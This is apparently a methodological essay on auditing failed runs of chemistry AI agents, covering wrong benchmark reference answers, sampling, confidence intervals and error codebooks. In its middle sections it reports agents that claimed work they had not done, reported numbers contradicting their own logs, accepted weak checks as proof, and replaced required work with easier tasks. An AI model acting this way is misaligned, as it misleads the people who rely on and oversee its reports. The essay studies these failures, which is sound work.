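The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) favoured questions with wrong reference answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who made the exam, explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first tried each question on several language models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human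 reviewers then reduced the number. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) states that reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and a filter keeps only the questions that models fail. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions also stay in, because a correct answer doesn't match the wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions has then risen from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240) before any reviewer sees them. Any filter that keeps only what models fail will have this effect.

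In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered 321 text-only questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse used Crow, its agent for searching scientific literature, and independent subject experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers (roughly 96) and supported about 50% (roughly 160). The remaining 20% or so (roughly 64) depended on interpretation.

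The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* likewise describes a combination of human review and AI analysis, so the 30% figure does not rest on chemists' judgment alone. A paper that contradicts an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong, since the paper may be mistaken or concern slightly different conditions.

### The makers' reply

Before release, the makers ran two audits of their own, each on 200 questions from the whole exam. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the makers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the makers removed or revised questions with similar faults. After the second, they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%.

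In response to FutureHouse, they also cite a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions.

| Questions | What counts as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 321 in chemistry and biology (FutureHouse) | Published literature contradicts the answer | about 30% |
| Biology, chemistry and health (makers) | One expert dissents | 25% |
| Biology, chemistry and health (makers) | Several reviewers consider the question | about 18% |
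| Sample of the whole exam (makers) | Disagreement after discussion with the author | 15.4% |

The makers argue that a single reviewer can miss a decisive fact, such as one in a decades-old paper. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may be unable to confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

These are good reasons to distrust a lone objection, and the drop from 25% to 18% supports them. But their procedure may err in the other direction, because it gives a say to the question's author, who could win up to $5,000 and co-authorship for an accepted question. None of the four figures isolates chemistry, so the rate for chemistry could be higher or lower. Even the lowest figure would matter in an audit, because it is larger than the 13.7% of failures that the StructChem study attributed to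 incorrect formulas.

The exam's automatic judge can't correct any of this. It is a language model that compares each response with the reference answer and is instructed to "not argue for any answer different than" that one. This keeps grading consistent, but an expert auditor has to be free to argue for a different answer.

### Revised versions of the exam

FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and HLE's makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep correcting. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts and language models, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain.

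One of the revised chemistry questions asked about a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules. The masses in the question were wrong, and no answer could satisfy them. An expert auditing a model's failure on this question would have searched the model's reasoning for an error that the question had made unavoidable.

Zhai and colleagues also checked the written solutions. Among the chemistry questions that did not pass unchanged, they accepted 67.3% of the final answers but rejected 70.3% of the solutions. So an annotator who finds the agent's first error by comparing its steps with the official solution may be relying on a faulty derivation, even when the official answer is right.

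They then tested models on the text-only questions, from all subjects, whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and the other models gained about 30 to 40 percentage points. Chemistry gained less than physics or biology. The method may explain part of the gain, because the reviewers used frontier models' answers as evidence when they looked for faulty questions.

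GPT-5.2 still failed almost half of the corrected questions, so an expert who finds a wrong reference answer still has to judge whether the model's answer was right.

### Judging the answer before explaining the failure

The expert should therefore first read the task and the artifact and decide whether the answer is acceptable chemistry, preferably before seeing the reference or the agent's reasoning. The expert should search the trace for a cause only if the answer is unacceptable. The verdicts must include "grader or reference at fault" and also "undecided", since Zhai and colleagues left more than a quarter of their questions unsettled. Before excusing a run, it is safer to ask for a second chemist's agreement or a published source.

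Allowing a verdict that the answer was acceptable can change which kind of error looks most common. Suppose annotators sort 100 failed runs into three categories, and a chemist then finds 20 of the answers acceptable. Suppose also that 15 of those 20 were labeled "wrong knowledge", because annotators can easily mistake an unfamiliar but valid answer for ignorance. Removing those 15 from the category could make another category the most common.

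| Category | Before | Excused | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 40 (40%) | 15 | 25 (31%) |
| Wrong reasoning | 35 (35%) | 4 | 31 (39%) |
| Tool error | 25 (25%) | 1 | 24 (30%) |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Wrong knowledge was the largest category and is now second, barely ahead of tool errors. If the excused runs had come from the three categories in proportion to their sizes (8, 7 and 5), the shares would not have changed. A researcher therefore needs to know the excused runs' labels as well as their number.

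Faulty references also account for a larger share of failures as agents improve, for the same reason that the exam's filter collected faulty questions. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have faulty references that agents never match. An agent that solves 45 of the other 90 tasks fails 55 in total, and the faulty references account for 18% of those failures. An agent that solves 81 of the 90 fails 19 in total, and the faulty references account for 53%.

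## Which runs should the expert read?

A chemist who spent ten minutes on each of the 9,587 failed answers in *Crucible* would need about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, to read them all. Most audits therefore cover a selection of runs, and how researchers select them determines what the published percentages describe.

### Four ways to choose

Reading every failure is practical in a small study such as StructChem, which had a little over 100. The counts then have no sampling error for those runs, but they are still an uncertain guide to new tasks or to repeat runs of the same tasks.

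In a random sample, each failed run has the same chance of selection, so the share of an error type in the sample estimates its share among all failures. But weak models and hard tasks dominate the sample. If model A fails 900 tasks and model B fails 100, a random sample of 100 failures will contain only about ten from B, which is too few to learn much about how B fails.

A stratified sample takes a set number of runs from each model or task. Suppose model A has nine times as many failures as model B, and an expert who reads 50 failures from each finds tool errors in 10 of A's and 30 of B's. The two rates, 20% and 60%, can be compared directly. The combined rate of 40% is not the overall rate, because B makes up half the sample but only a tenth of all failures. Weighting each model's rate by its share of failures gives an overall estimate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%.

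Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had to correct for uneven sampling in *Beyond fabrication*. They labelled by hand 256 numbers from research papers that AI agents had written. Numbers that their own program could trace to a source made up about 40% of this sample but only about 23% of the total. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 (89%) did occur in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. Weighting each number by how many it stood for lowered that share to 81%.

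Hand-picked cases, such as the run with the miswritten DMAP, can show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not how often it happens. Researchers also have good reason to publish the runs that are easiest to explain, which may not be typical.

### Runs that disappear before the reading starts

Many studies discard some runs before sampling. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They took the runs from two public collections and dropped every trace longer than 200,000 characters, reasoning that nobody reads that much in one pass. The limit removed one of the 184 traces in the first collection, Who&When, but six of the 19 in the second, MAD. The remaining MAD traces are mostly short, and Wang and colleagues include them only for completeness.

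Traces are often long because something went wrong, such as an agent repeating a failed step dozens of times. A limit on trace length would remove some kinds of failure more than others. It would also remove some chemistry tasks more than others, since Ríos-García and colleagues' runs on dissolved ions were much longer than those on spectra.

Error analyses also often exclude runs that crash. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all the Who&When traces and found that 26 of the 58 runs from the Magentic-One system ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the collection had blamed 21 of these 25 failures on agents other than the coordinating agent, even though the filter had rejected the coordinating agent's request.

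Crashed runs are better counted in their own category, because dropping them discards 45% of this system's failures, and keeping them unmarked may lead an auditor to blame an agent for an answer that came from the scaffold. The 45% figure is more reliable than the study's other results because it comes from a simple text search. A language model did the rest of the labelling, and no human checked how well its labels agreed with an expert's.

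Vague descriptions can hide the exclusion of some runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an error-locating method on 175 "valid" runs from a third collection. To interpret the result, readers need to know how many runs were invalid and why.

### Why successful runs matter

The StructChem and ChemToolAgent audits sorted only failures. This can make a behavior look like the main cause of failure even when it is almost as common in successful runs. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and fails 100. An expert finds that it skipped a check of its result in 60 of the failures, and concludes that skipped checks are the main problem. A second expert then reads the 100 successes and finds that the agent skipped the check in 50 of those too.

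| | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the check | 60 | 50 | 110 | 55% |
| Made the check | 40 | 50 | 90 | 44% |

Runs that skipped the check failed only slightly more often. Even if skipping it caused the whole difference, making the agent check every time would lower the failure rate of the 110 runs that skipped it to 44%. That would prevent about 11 failures, far fewer than the 60 the first expert would have hoped to prevent. The difference may also be due to chance, since the check was missing 10 percentage points more often among failures, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

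The table also doesn't show how much the check helps. If the agent tends to skip the check on easy tasks, which it would pass anyway, skipping will look less harmful than it is. Comparing failed and successful runs on the same task fixes this.

### A study that read both

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison outside chemistry in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In their systems, usually three to seven language models answered a question separately, saw each other's answers, and revised their own over several rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. The models were open-weight and well behind today's best, so the method matters more here than the exact rates.

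The systems failed 3,543 of 7,300 tasks. Pitre and colleagues built their categories from the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. The most common broad category was "recovery", meaning that the models did not correct an earlier mistake, and it appeared in 94.9% of these failures. The filter favours this result, because a debate that ends after one round leaves no later chance to correct a mistake. But even if none of the 332 excluded failures belonged in the category, its share would still be 86%.

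Pitre and colleagues tested the categories on 200 failed debates drawn at random. They gave each debate to three annotators, who described in their own words what had gone wrong before they saw the categories, so the list couldn't influence their descriptions. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the narrow categories and 98.1% fitted a broad one. The researchers did this matching themselves, and reading vague descriptions generously would raise both figures. When the annotators later chose labels from the list, their choices overlapped by 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones, where 1 means identical sets of labels.

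They also had a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, list the errors in each of 500 debates that had ended with the right answer. The model did not see the reference answer or whether the debate had succeeded. It had to support every error with a quotation and could return an empty list. It found at least one error in 91.2% of these debates, and 2.4 errors on average.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Ratio |
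|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% | 2.6 |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% | 3.6 |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 8% | 60% | 7.5 |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% | 3.5 |

Reasoning errors appeared in a third of the failed debates and were just as common in the successful ones. Someone who had read only the failures would have missed this and might have set out to improve the models' reasoning. Pitre and colleagues conclude that mistakes are normal in both groups, and that the groups differ in whether the models recover from them.

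The large ratios are less reliable than they look because the failures were labelled using a different procedure. Its instructions were written on the assumption that the debate had failed and called for three to eight labels, which encourages a model to find faults, much as hindsight bias does with people. Communication errors even appeared more often in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%), which Pitre and colleagues attribute to the different instructions. They therefore interpret only the large gaps.

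The label "persistent wrong framing" also almost implies failure, because models that keep a wrong view of the question until the end will usually get the answer wrong. A chemistry audit would have the same problem with a category such as "settled on the wrong molecule".

For a fairer comparison in the study's appendix, Pitre and colleagues took 152 questions and paired a debate that reached the right answer with one that reached a wrong answer. A model labelled all 304 debates without being shown the outcomes, and it found premature consensus in 134 of them. Those 134 were split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, whereas the ratio of 3.5 in the table would mean about 104 wrong ones. Debates labelled as failing to resolve a disagreement were also split almost evenly.

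This second comparison uses somewhat different definitions and includes only questions that the systems sometimes got right. But it compares failures and successes on the same question and treats both alike, so it is the better test of whether an error distinguishes them. On this evidence, premature consensus may be little more than a common feature of these debates.

Chemists could copy the paired design by running an agent several times on each task and reading one successful run and one failed run. Hiding the grade would not fully hide the outcome, since a chemist who can solve the task will recognise a wrong molecule. Having the chemist label the steps in order and see the final answer last would help.

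### Traces or final outputs?

An auditor who read only the artifacts could cover more runs, because artifacts are much quicker to read than traces. Research papers written by agents are a good test of what that auditor would miss. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own published or recent work. Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies, two of them in computational chemistry, and had to submit a paper with the code and logs behind it.

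A grading agent built on GPT-6 Astra checked the 135 submissions against conditions that the scientists had reviewed and edited. None met all of them, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether the paper can be trusted as an account of the work. A submission could fail in several ways:

- In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
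- In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done.

Many of these faults are invisible in the manuscript. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the same submissions, describe an agent that reported 400 rounds of training when its logs show 320. Another reported 1.57 as the number for the extra operations its method needs on a quantum computer, but in the agent's files 1.57 is a time in seconds. A program that only checks whether a number occurs somewhere in the files would miss such cases. In their tests, this simple check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The equivalent in a chemistry run would be reporting an energy that the agent had computed for a different conformer.

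A reader of the papers alone could catch some of the 114, because some contradictions also show in the text. The figure also depends on the grader. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original grader had passed six.

Reading the finished paper can also reveal weaknesses that checking it against the run's files does not. One scientist complained that an agent had summarised earlier work without using it to motivate its method. The grading agent, with access to the code and logs, had rated the same discussion as substantive.

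A trace also contains mistakes that the agent later repaired. In one of the computational chemistry runs, Claude Opus 4.8 was studying where a neural network mispredicts the energies of molecules. At step 1929 it declared its paper "verified end to end". More than 500 steps later it noticed that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features it had used to describe the molecules, and it added the rest. Because the corrected table shows no sign of the omission, an auditor needs the trace to judge how well the agent checks its work. An auditor trying to explain the final result should not count the omission as a cause.

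A reasonable compromise is to judge the artifacts of many runs and read the traces of a random subset. Lee and colleagues sampled 64 traces at random and looked for three behaviours they had chosen in advance. A language model proposed the labels and three of the researchers checked them.

| Behaviour | Traces out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Lenient self-verification: the agent accepts weak checks as proof that its work is complete | 58 |
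| Insufficient backtracking: it notices a shortfall but carries on | 34 |
| Scope reduction: it replaces the required work with something easier | 21 |

No submission met the scientists' standard, so there were no successful runs to compare these traces with. Lenient checking may be just as common in runs that produce good research. When every run fails, an auditor can still compare the better runs with the worse ones, for example by the share of conditions each met.

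### How many runs are enough?

Lenient self-verification appeared in 58 of 64 traces, or 91%. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 58/64 and n = 64, this gives 0.883 ± 0.073, or about 81% to 96%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives 83% to 98%, but it works badly for shares near 0% or 100%. If all 64 traces had shown the behaviour, its margin of error would have been zero.

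The interval doesn't account for how the sample was drawn, which matters a lot here. Lee and colleagues write that the sample, drawn from 105 submissions, spans all nine agents, but they list traces from only seven. The missing two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are among the only three agents that passed the integrity check on any submission. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed lenient self-verification in 6 of its 12 traces, while the other six agents in the sample showed it in all 52 of theirs.

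The range of 81% to 96% therefore describes this mix of agents and may be far too high for the best ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol alone, 6 of 12 gives an interval of 25% to 75%. An audit meant to compare agents should set the number of traces for each agent in advance.

The next table shows how the interval narrows for an error type that appears in 30% of the runs an expert reads. Halving the interval's width requires reading about four times as many runs.

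| Runs read | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 200 | 24% to 37% |
| 400 | 26% to 35% |

Sometimes an expert never sees a certain type of error, such as a dangerous instruction in a synthesis protocol. If the error occurs in a fraction p of failed runs, the chance of missing it in n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). If an expert reads 100 failed runs and finds no dangerous instruction, the rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be nearly 290 runs in a set of failures as large as *Crucible*'s.

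All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same question are not. If a sample contains m runs of each question, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always show the same error. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

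In ChemToolAgent's exam audit, at least 58 of the 64 errors were reasoning errors, and the 64 probably came from three runs of each question. If the correlation between errors on the same question (ρ) were 0.7, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, and the 64 errors would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval for the share of reasoning errors would then widen from 81–96% to 74–97%. This correction is rough because the agent did not fail every question three times. When some questions contribute more errors than others, researchers can instead draw whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculate the share thousands of times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues resampled whole submissions this way because numbers from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together.

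To estimate how common an error is, an expert with time for 100 runs should therefore read one run on each of 100 questions rather than five runs on each of 20. If ρ is 0.5, the second sample would give only about as much information as 33 independent runs. Repeated runs are more useful for finding out which errors matter, because the expert can compare successes and failures on the same question.

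## How are the error categories defined?

After choosing which runs to read, researchers need a codebook of written definitions, rules and examples that annotators use to assign error categories. Two chemists who agree about everything that happened in a run will still report different errors if their codebooks differ.

### Where categories come from

The ChemToolAgent audit based its categories on the parts of the agent: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools themselves. Categories like these show a developer which part to inspect. They work less well when an error involves two parts, as when an agent misuses a correct tool output.

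StructChem's categories instead follow the steps of a correct solution, which are finding the formulas and then reasoning from them. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to 142 failed runs by agents handling flight bookings, shop orders, files, customer records or medical records. They divided each task into subtasks, roughly one per tool call, and split a call further if it involved two decisions. They split changing a flight reservation, for example, into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and then making it.

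A chemist could divide an energy calculation in the same way, into choosing the geometry, the charge and spin, the method, and the basis set. An annotator would then record a wrong spin state at the step where the agent entered it. But this approach requires a known correct path. The benchmarks in *Aegis* supply the expected tool calls for each task, but a synthesis step that differs from the reference route may not be a mistake.

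Song and colleagues also chose their categories to help identify fixes. They separate exploration failures, in which the agent doesn't gather the information it needs, from exploitation failures, in which it has the information but misuses it. Better search tools help with exploration, while tools that do the sorting and arithmetic help with exploitation. Runs that exceed the turn or token limit form a separate group.

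Other codebooks describe what the agent visibly does, such as repeating a tool call or giving up. Annotators can apply these categories without deciding which component was at fault. But the categories are little help in choosing a fix, since an agent may repeat a call because the tool's instructions are unclear, because an earlier result has dropped out of its context, or because it failed to generate a better next step.

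### Building categories from the traces

Researchers can also start without a list of error categories and build one from the traces. Sociologists call this grounded theory. They first describe in their own words whatever looks wrong in each trace. They compare each new description with the earlier ones, merge those that describe the same problem, and split those that cover two. They stop when further traces no longer produce new categories.

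The best-known example for agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They built it from 150 traces of systems in which several language models work together. Annotators labelled traces independently, compared their labels, revised the definitions and repeated the exercise. The result was 14 failure modes in three groups:

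- **System design**, which includes disobeying the task specification and repeating steps.
- **Misalignment between agents**, which includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.
- **Task verification**, which includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

The annotators, who were trained on the scheme, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A newcomer with only the written definitions would probably agree with them less often.

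In the *Crucible* run on hydroxide and fluoromethane, the agent chose a basis set without diffuse functions. One chemist might label this "wrong knowledge" and another "wrong tool input", and both definitions fit. When they compare labels, they might notice that the agent mentions the missing functions near the end of the trace, so it probably knew about them. They could then revise the definitions so that "wrong knowledge" applies only if nothing in the trace shows that the agent knew the relevant fact.

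Chemists would do better to copy MAST's method than its list of 14 failure modes, because none of the modes describes a chemical mistake. The list also fits some multi-agent systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that hide their working information from one another. It has no counterpart for three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, because the agents share no conversation, and it adds some modes that MAST lacks, such as "undiscovered capability".

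Definitions can also change when other researchers reuse a list. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists MAST's mode 2.4 as information withholding. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses mode 2.4 for agents that interpret the same target differently, as the closest match for a case that fits no single mode. Counts of mode 2.4 from these two studies would not be comparable.

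MAST's failure modes also occur in successful runs, as errors did in Pitre and colleagues' debates. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the failure mode of approving a wrong result appeared in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. A definition should therefore describe what the agent did, so that an annotator can apply it without knowing whether the run succeeded.

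### Labelling 773 traces step by step

Ríos-García and colleagues applied a codebook of 19 markers (six positive, one neutral and 12 negative) to 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Two domain experts first labelled several traces and discussed borderline cases. They then split the traces by scientific domain, so only one person labelled each trace. A step could receive more than one marker.

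The table adds together the published counts for the two scaffolds, ReAct and tool calling.

| Marker | What the agent does | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | | | | |
| Validation attempt | Checks a result | 791 | 642 | 1,433 |
| Reasoning statement | Connects a hypothesis to evidence | 682 | 118 | 800 |
| Planning statement | States a plan before acting | 274 | 94 | 368 |
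| Correct submission | Submits an answer in the required format | 265 | 63 | 328 |
| Backtrack trigger | Recognises a dead end and changes course | 121 | 55 | 176 |
| To-do list | Consults a list of tasks | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| **Neutral** | Nothing remarkable | 2,407 | 2,068 | 4,475 |
| **Negative** | | | | |
| Loop | Repeats tool calls without using new information | 656 | 809 | 1,465 |
| Wrong reasoning | Reasons its way to a wrong conclusion | 651 | 322 | 973 |
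| Unnecessary tool use | Calls a tool it does not need | 202 | 106 | 308 |
| Missing validation | Omits a check that was needed | 135 | 141 | 276 |
| Hallucination | Asserts something invented or unjustified | 101 | 167 | 268 |
| Nonsense | Writes something incoherent or inconsistent | 24 | 204 | 228 |
| Wrong planning | States a faulty plan | 135 | 76 | 211 |
| Early final answer | Answers without enough justification | 45 | 133 | 178 |
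| Syntax error | Writes malformed output | 25 | 120 | 145 |
| Inefficient tool call | Gives the right tool a poor query | 56 | 81 | 137 |
| Iteration limit | Runs out of allowed steps | 40 | 54 | 94 |
| Giving up | Says it cannot solve the task | 33 | 54 | 87 |
| Misunderstood tool | No published definition | 34 | 4 | 38 |

Loops and wrong reasoning make up 55% of the negative markers. The counts pool all eight domains, including resistor circuits and atomic force microscopy as well as spectra and synthesis planning, so they do not describe chemistry errors alone.

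The counts also depend on the length of the traces. Suppose an agent gets stuck in one of ten runs and repeats a call 30 times, then makes a single reasoning error in each of the other nine. Counting steps gives 30 loops and nine reasoning errors, which would make looping look like the main problem even though it occurred in only one run. The published totals don't include how many traces contain each marker, so readers can't tell from them which problem affects more runs.

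The comparison between the two models depends on the choice of denominator. Claude has twice as many "wrong reasoning" markers as GPT-4o, although it scored higher on most tasks. But it also wrote far more reasoning that an expert could mark. For each positive reasoning statement, the experts marked about one piece of wrong reasoning in Claude's traces and 2.7 in GPT-4o's. By that measure Claude reasons better, which fits the scores. Neither comparison is quite fair, because experts can find few mistakes when a model writes little reasoning.

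The last marker in the table, "misunderstood tool", appears in the counts but not among the 19 definitions. Of its 38 uses, 31 come from Claude under tool calling, and Ríos-García and colleagues interpret this as a failure specific to that combination. They may be right, but without a definition readers can't tell how the marker differs from "inefficient tool call" or "wrong planning". If an expert added it partway through labelling, the traces labelled earlier would also lack it regardless of what the agent did.

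"Correct submission" is defined as any answer in the required format, right or wrong, but the experts may have gone by the marker's name and used it for right answers. Claude has 265 of these markers and GPT-4o has 63, a gap that looks more like a difference in the models' success rates than in their formatting. Whichever meaning the experts used, the 328 markers are not a reliable basis for estimating how many runs succeeded.

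Assigning one expert to each domain also makes it harder to compare domains. If more hallucinations were marked in the traces on spectra than in those on dissolved ions, the cause could be the task or a stricter expert. Comparisons between models or scaffolds within one domain are safer, because the same expert read all the traces.

### How many errors should an annotator record?

A codebook must state whether a label applies to a step or to a whole run, and whether an annotator may assign more than one label. Using a single label per run makes the percentages add up to 100% and stops long runs from dominating the counts, but it loses information, as in the ChemToolAgent run labelled "wrong input format".

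Song and colleagues object to a single broad label for another reason: it can cover failures that need different repairs. "Incorrect information retrieval", for example, could mean that the agent misread a tool's response, never fetched one piece of data, or misunderstood the task. They still assign one category per failed run, but attach it to the first subtask that failed. They ignore slips, such as a mistyped command, that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome.

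With this rule, annotators know where to stop, and they avoid counting the consequences of one early mistake as several errors. Song and colleagues say that the rule identifies the root cause, but this is true only if the run would have succeeded without the first error, which the rule does not require annotators to check.

Song and colleagues' own results show how much can go wrong after the first error. In the online shop tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 11 of 30 runs. Five failures came from errors in processing tool outputs, five from hitting a limit, and none from failing to follow the user's instructions. They then changed the tools, for example by having them return products sorted by price. Errors in processing outputs fell to one and no run hit a limit, but three runs now failed because the agent did not follow the user's instructions. A developer relying on the original labels would not have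 expected that category to matter.

First-error rules also favour categories of error that tend to occur early in a solution. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,340 textbook problems in materials science. They manually reviewed wrong answers and defined five categories: misunderstanding the problem, gaps in knowledge, a flawed strategy, calculation errors and invented content. A language model then labelled the errors, counting only the first when a solution contained several.

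A model has to interpret a problem before it can calculate anything. Suppose 40 of 70 wrong solutions involve a misunderstanding of the problem, 50 contain bad arithmetic, and 20 have both faults.

| Error | All errors counted | Only the first error counted |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 40 | 40 |
| Calculation error | 50 | 30 |

Arithmetic errors are more common than misunderstandings when annotators count every error in a run, but less common when they count only the first. Recording every error and marking the first takes annotators longer, but it lets readers calculate both counts.

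A codebook also needs a residual category for errors that fit nowhere else. Without one, annotators have to force such errors into a poor match or leave them out. If many runs end up in the residual category, the codebook is missing a category. When Zhang and colleagues analysed questions with images, they excluded ambiguous cases, answers that a program could not parse, and errors of formatting alone. Misreading a figure accounted for 68.9% of the remaining 781 errors, so its share of all wrong answers must be lower.

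The categories are different for the image questions. Errors in reading data from figures and in spatial reasoning replace flawed strategy and invented content. The change makes sense, since a text-only problem has no figure to misread. But a drop in "invented content" from the text-only questions to the image questions would result from the change in categories, not from a difference in how the models behaved.

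### Misread, premature or a near neighbour?

*ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses narrower error categories than general ones such as "wrong reasoning", from which a chemist can learn little about how an identification went wrong. In the study, agents had to identify 200 substances in a simulated laboratory. An agent first sees only the sample's appearance, then requests one experiment at a time, such as adding a reagent or measuring a refractive index. It has up to ten rounds to name the substance.

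For runs that ended with a wrong name, Cai and colleagues assign exactly one of five categories.

| Category | Definition | Average share across eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | The decisive inference contradicts or misstates an observation | 37.3% |
| Premature | The agent names a substance before the evidence separates it from plausible alternatives, and no decisive misreading is involved | 42.5% |
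| Near-neighbor | The agent stays in the right chemical family but picks a close relative that shares the observed tests | 7.8% |
| Off-track | The evidence gives little support to the answer, which lies outside the plausible family | 10.6% |
| Other | None of the above | about 2% |

Two annotators with chemistry backgrounds labelled each of these runs independently and settled disagreements by discussion. *ChemDeduce* does not say alongside the definitions how often the annotators disagreed. The paper also scores the quality of each run's reasoning, but a language model assigns that score.

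The error categories cover only a minority of the failures. The published rates imply that, of 4,800 runs, about 1,020 gave a wrong name and 1,630 used up their ten rounds without a valid answer. Cai and colleagues count the second group separately and don't categorize it. This exclusion matters most for Kimi-K3, the least accurate model. They report that 58% of its errors were misreadings, but it gave a wrong name in only about 96 of its 457 failures, so misreadings account for about 56 failures, or 12%. For this model, it is more important to know why it so often failed to reach an answer.

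One of the printed runs shows where two categories overlap. The sample was resorcinol, a benzene ring with two OH groups, and the agent identified it as phenol, which has one. The agent had found that:

- the solution was weakly acidic;
- iron(III) chloride turned it blue-purple, which suggests an OH group attached to a benzene ring;
- sodium bicarbonate produced no bubbles, which argues against a carboxylic acid;
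- bromine water lost its colour and gave a white precipitate.

All four results fit both phenol and resorcinol, but in round five the agent declared the sample "uniquely locked as phenol". This is a near-neighbor error, because phenol is a close relative of resorcinol. The answer was also premature, because the agent stopped before running a test that could tell the two apart. Heating was one of the available operations, and phenol melts at about 41 °C while resorcinol melts at about 110 °C.

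Cai and colleagues describe the mistake as a failure to consider that different substances can behave alike, but they do not report which category they assigned it. Their definitions give misreading priority over premature conclusions, but include no similar rule for choosing between premature conclusions and near neighbours. If the annotators usually chose "premature" when both fit, the 7.8% would understate how often agents confuse near neighbours. A codebook could solve this by having annotators record separately whether the evidence was sufficient and how close the answer was to the right one.

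The label "premature" does not explain why the agent stopped early. Cai and colleagues point out that the agents did not know the exact round limit, so the limit did not put explicit pressure on them. But the prompt told them to "Identify in as few rounds as possible" and to avoid redundant verification, and some of the premature answers may come from this emphasis on speed. An early answer still broke the instructions, because the prompt also told agents to answer only when the evidence determined the substance uniquely.

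The error categories don't include faults in the simulated laboratory, much of which is run by a language model. Annotators compare the agent's conclusion with the observation the laboratory returned. If that observation was chemically wrong, the agent could reason soundly and still name the wrong substance, and the annotator would have to choose "other" or blame the agent. Two chemistry professors reviewed the laboratory's output for 40 substances and found it acceptable, so frequent faults are unlikely, but the review can't rule out occasional ones.

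### One run under four codebooks

In the isopropyl ester run, the agent found that the spectrum ruled out its candidate but submitted that candidate anyway. Applying four of the codebooks to the printed messages gives the following labels.

| Codebook | What receives a label | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemToolAgent | Each error | Wrong final answer, a type of reasoning error | The agent's analysis excludes the molecule that it submits |
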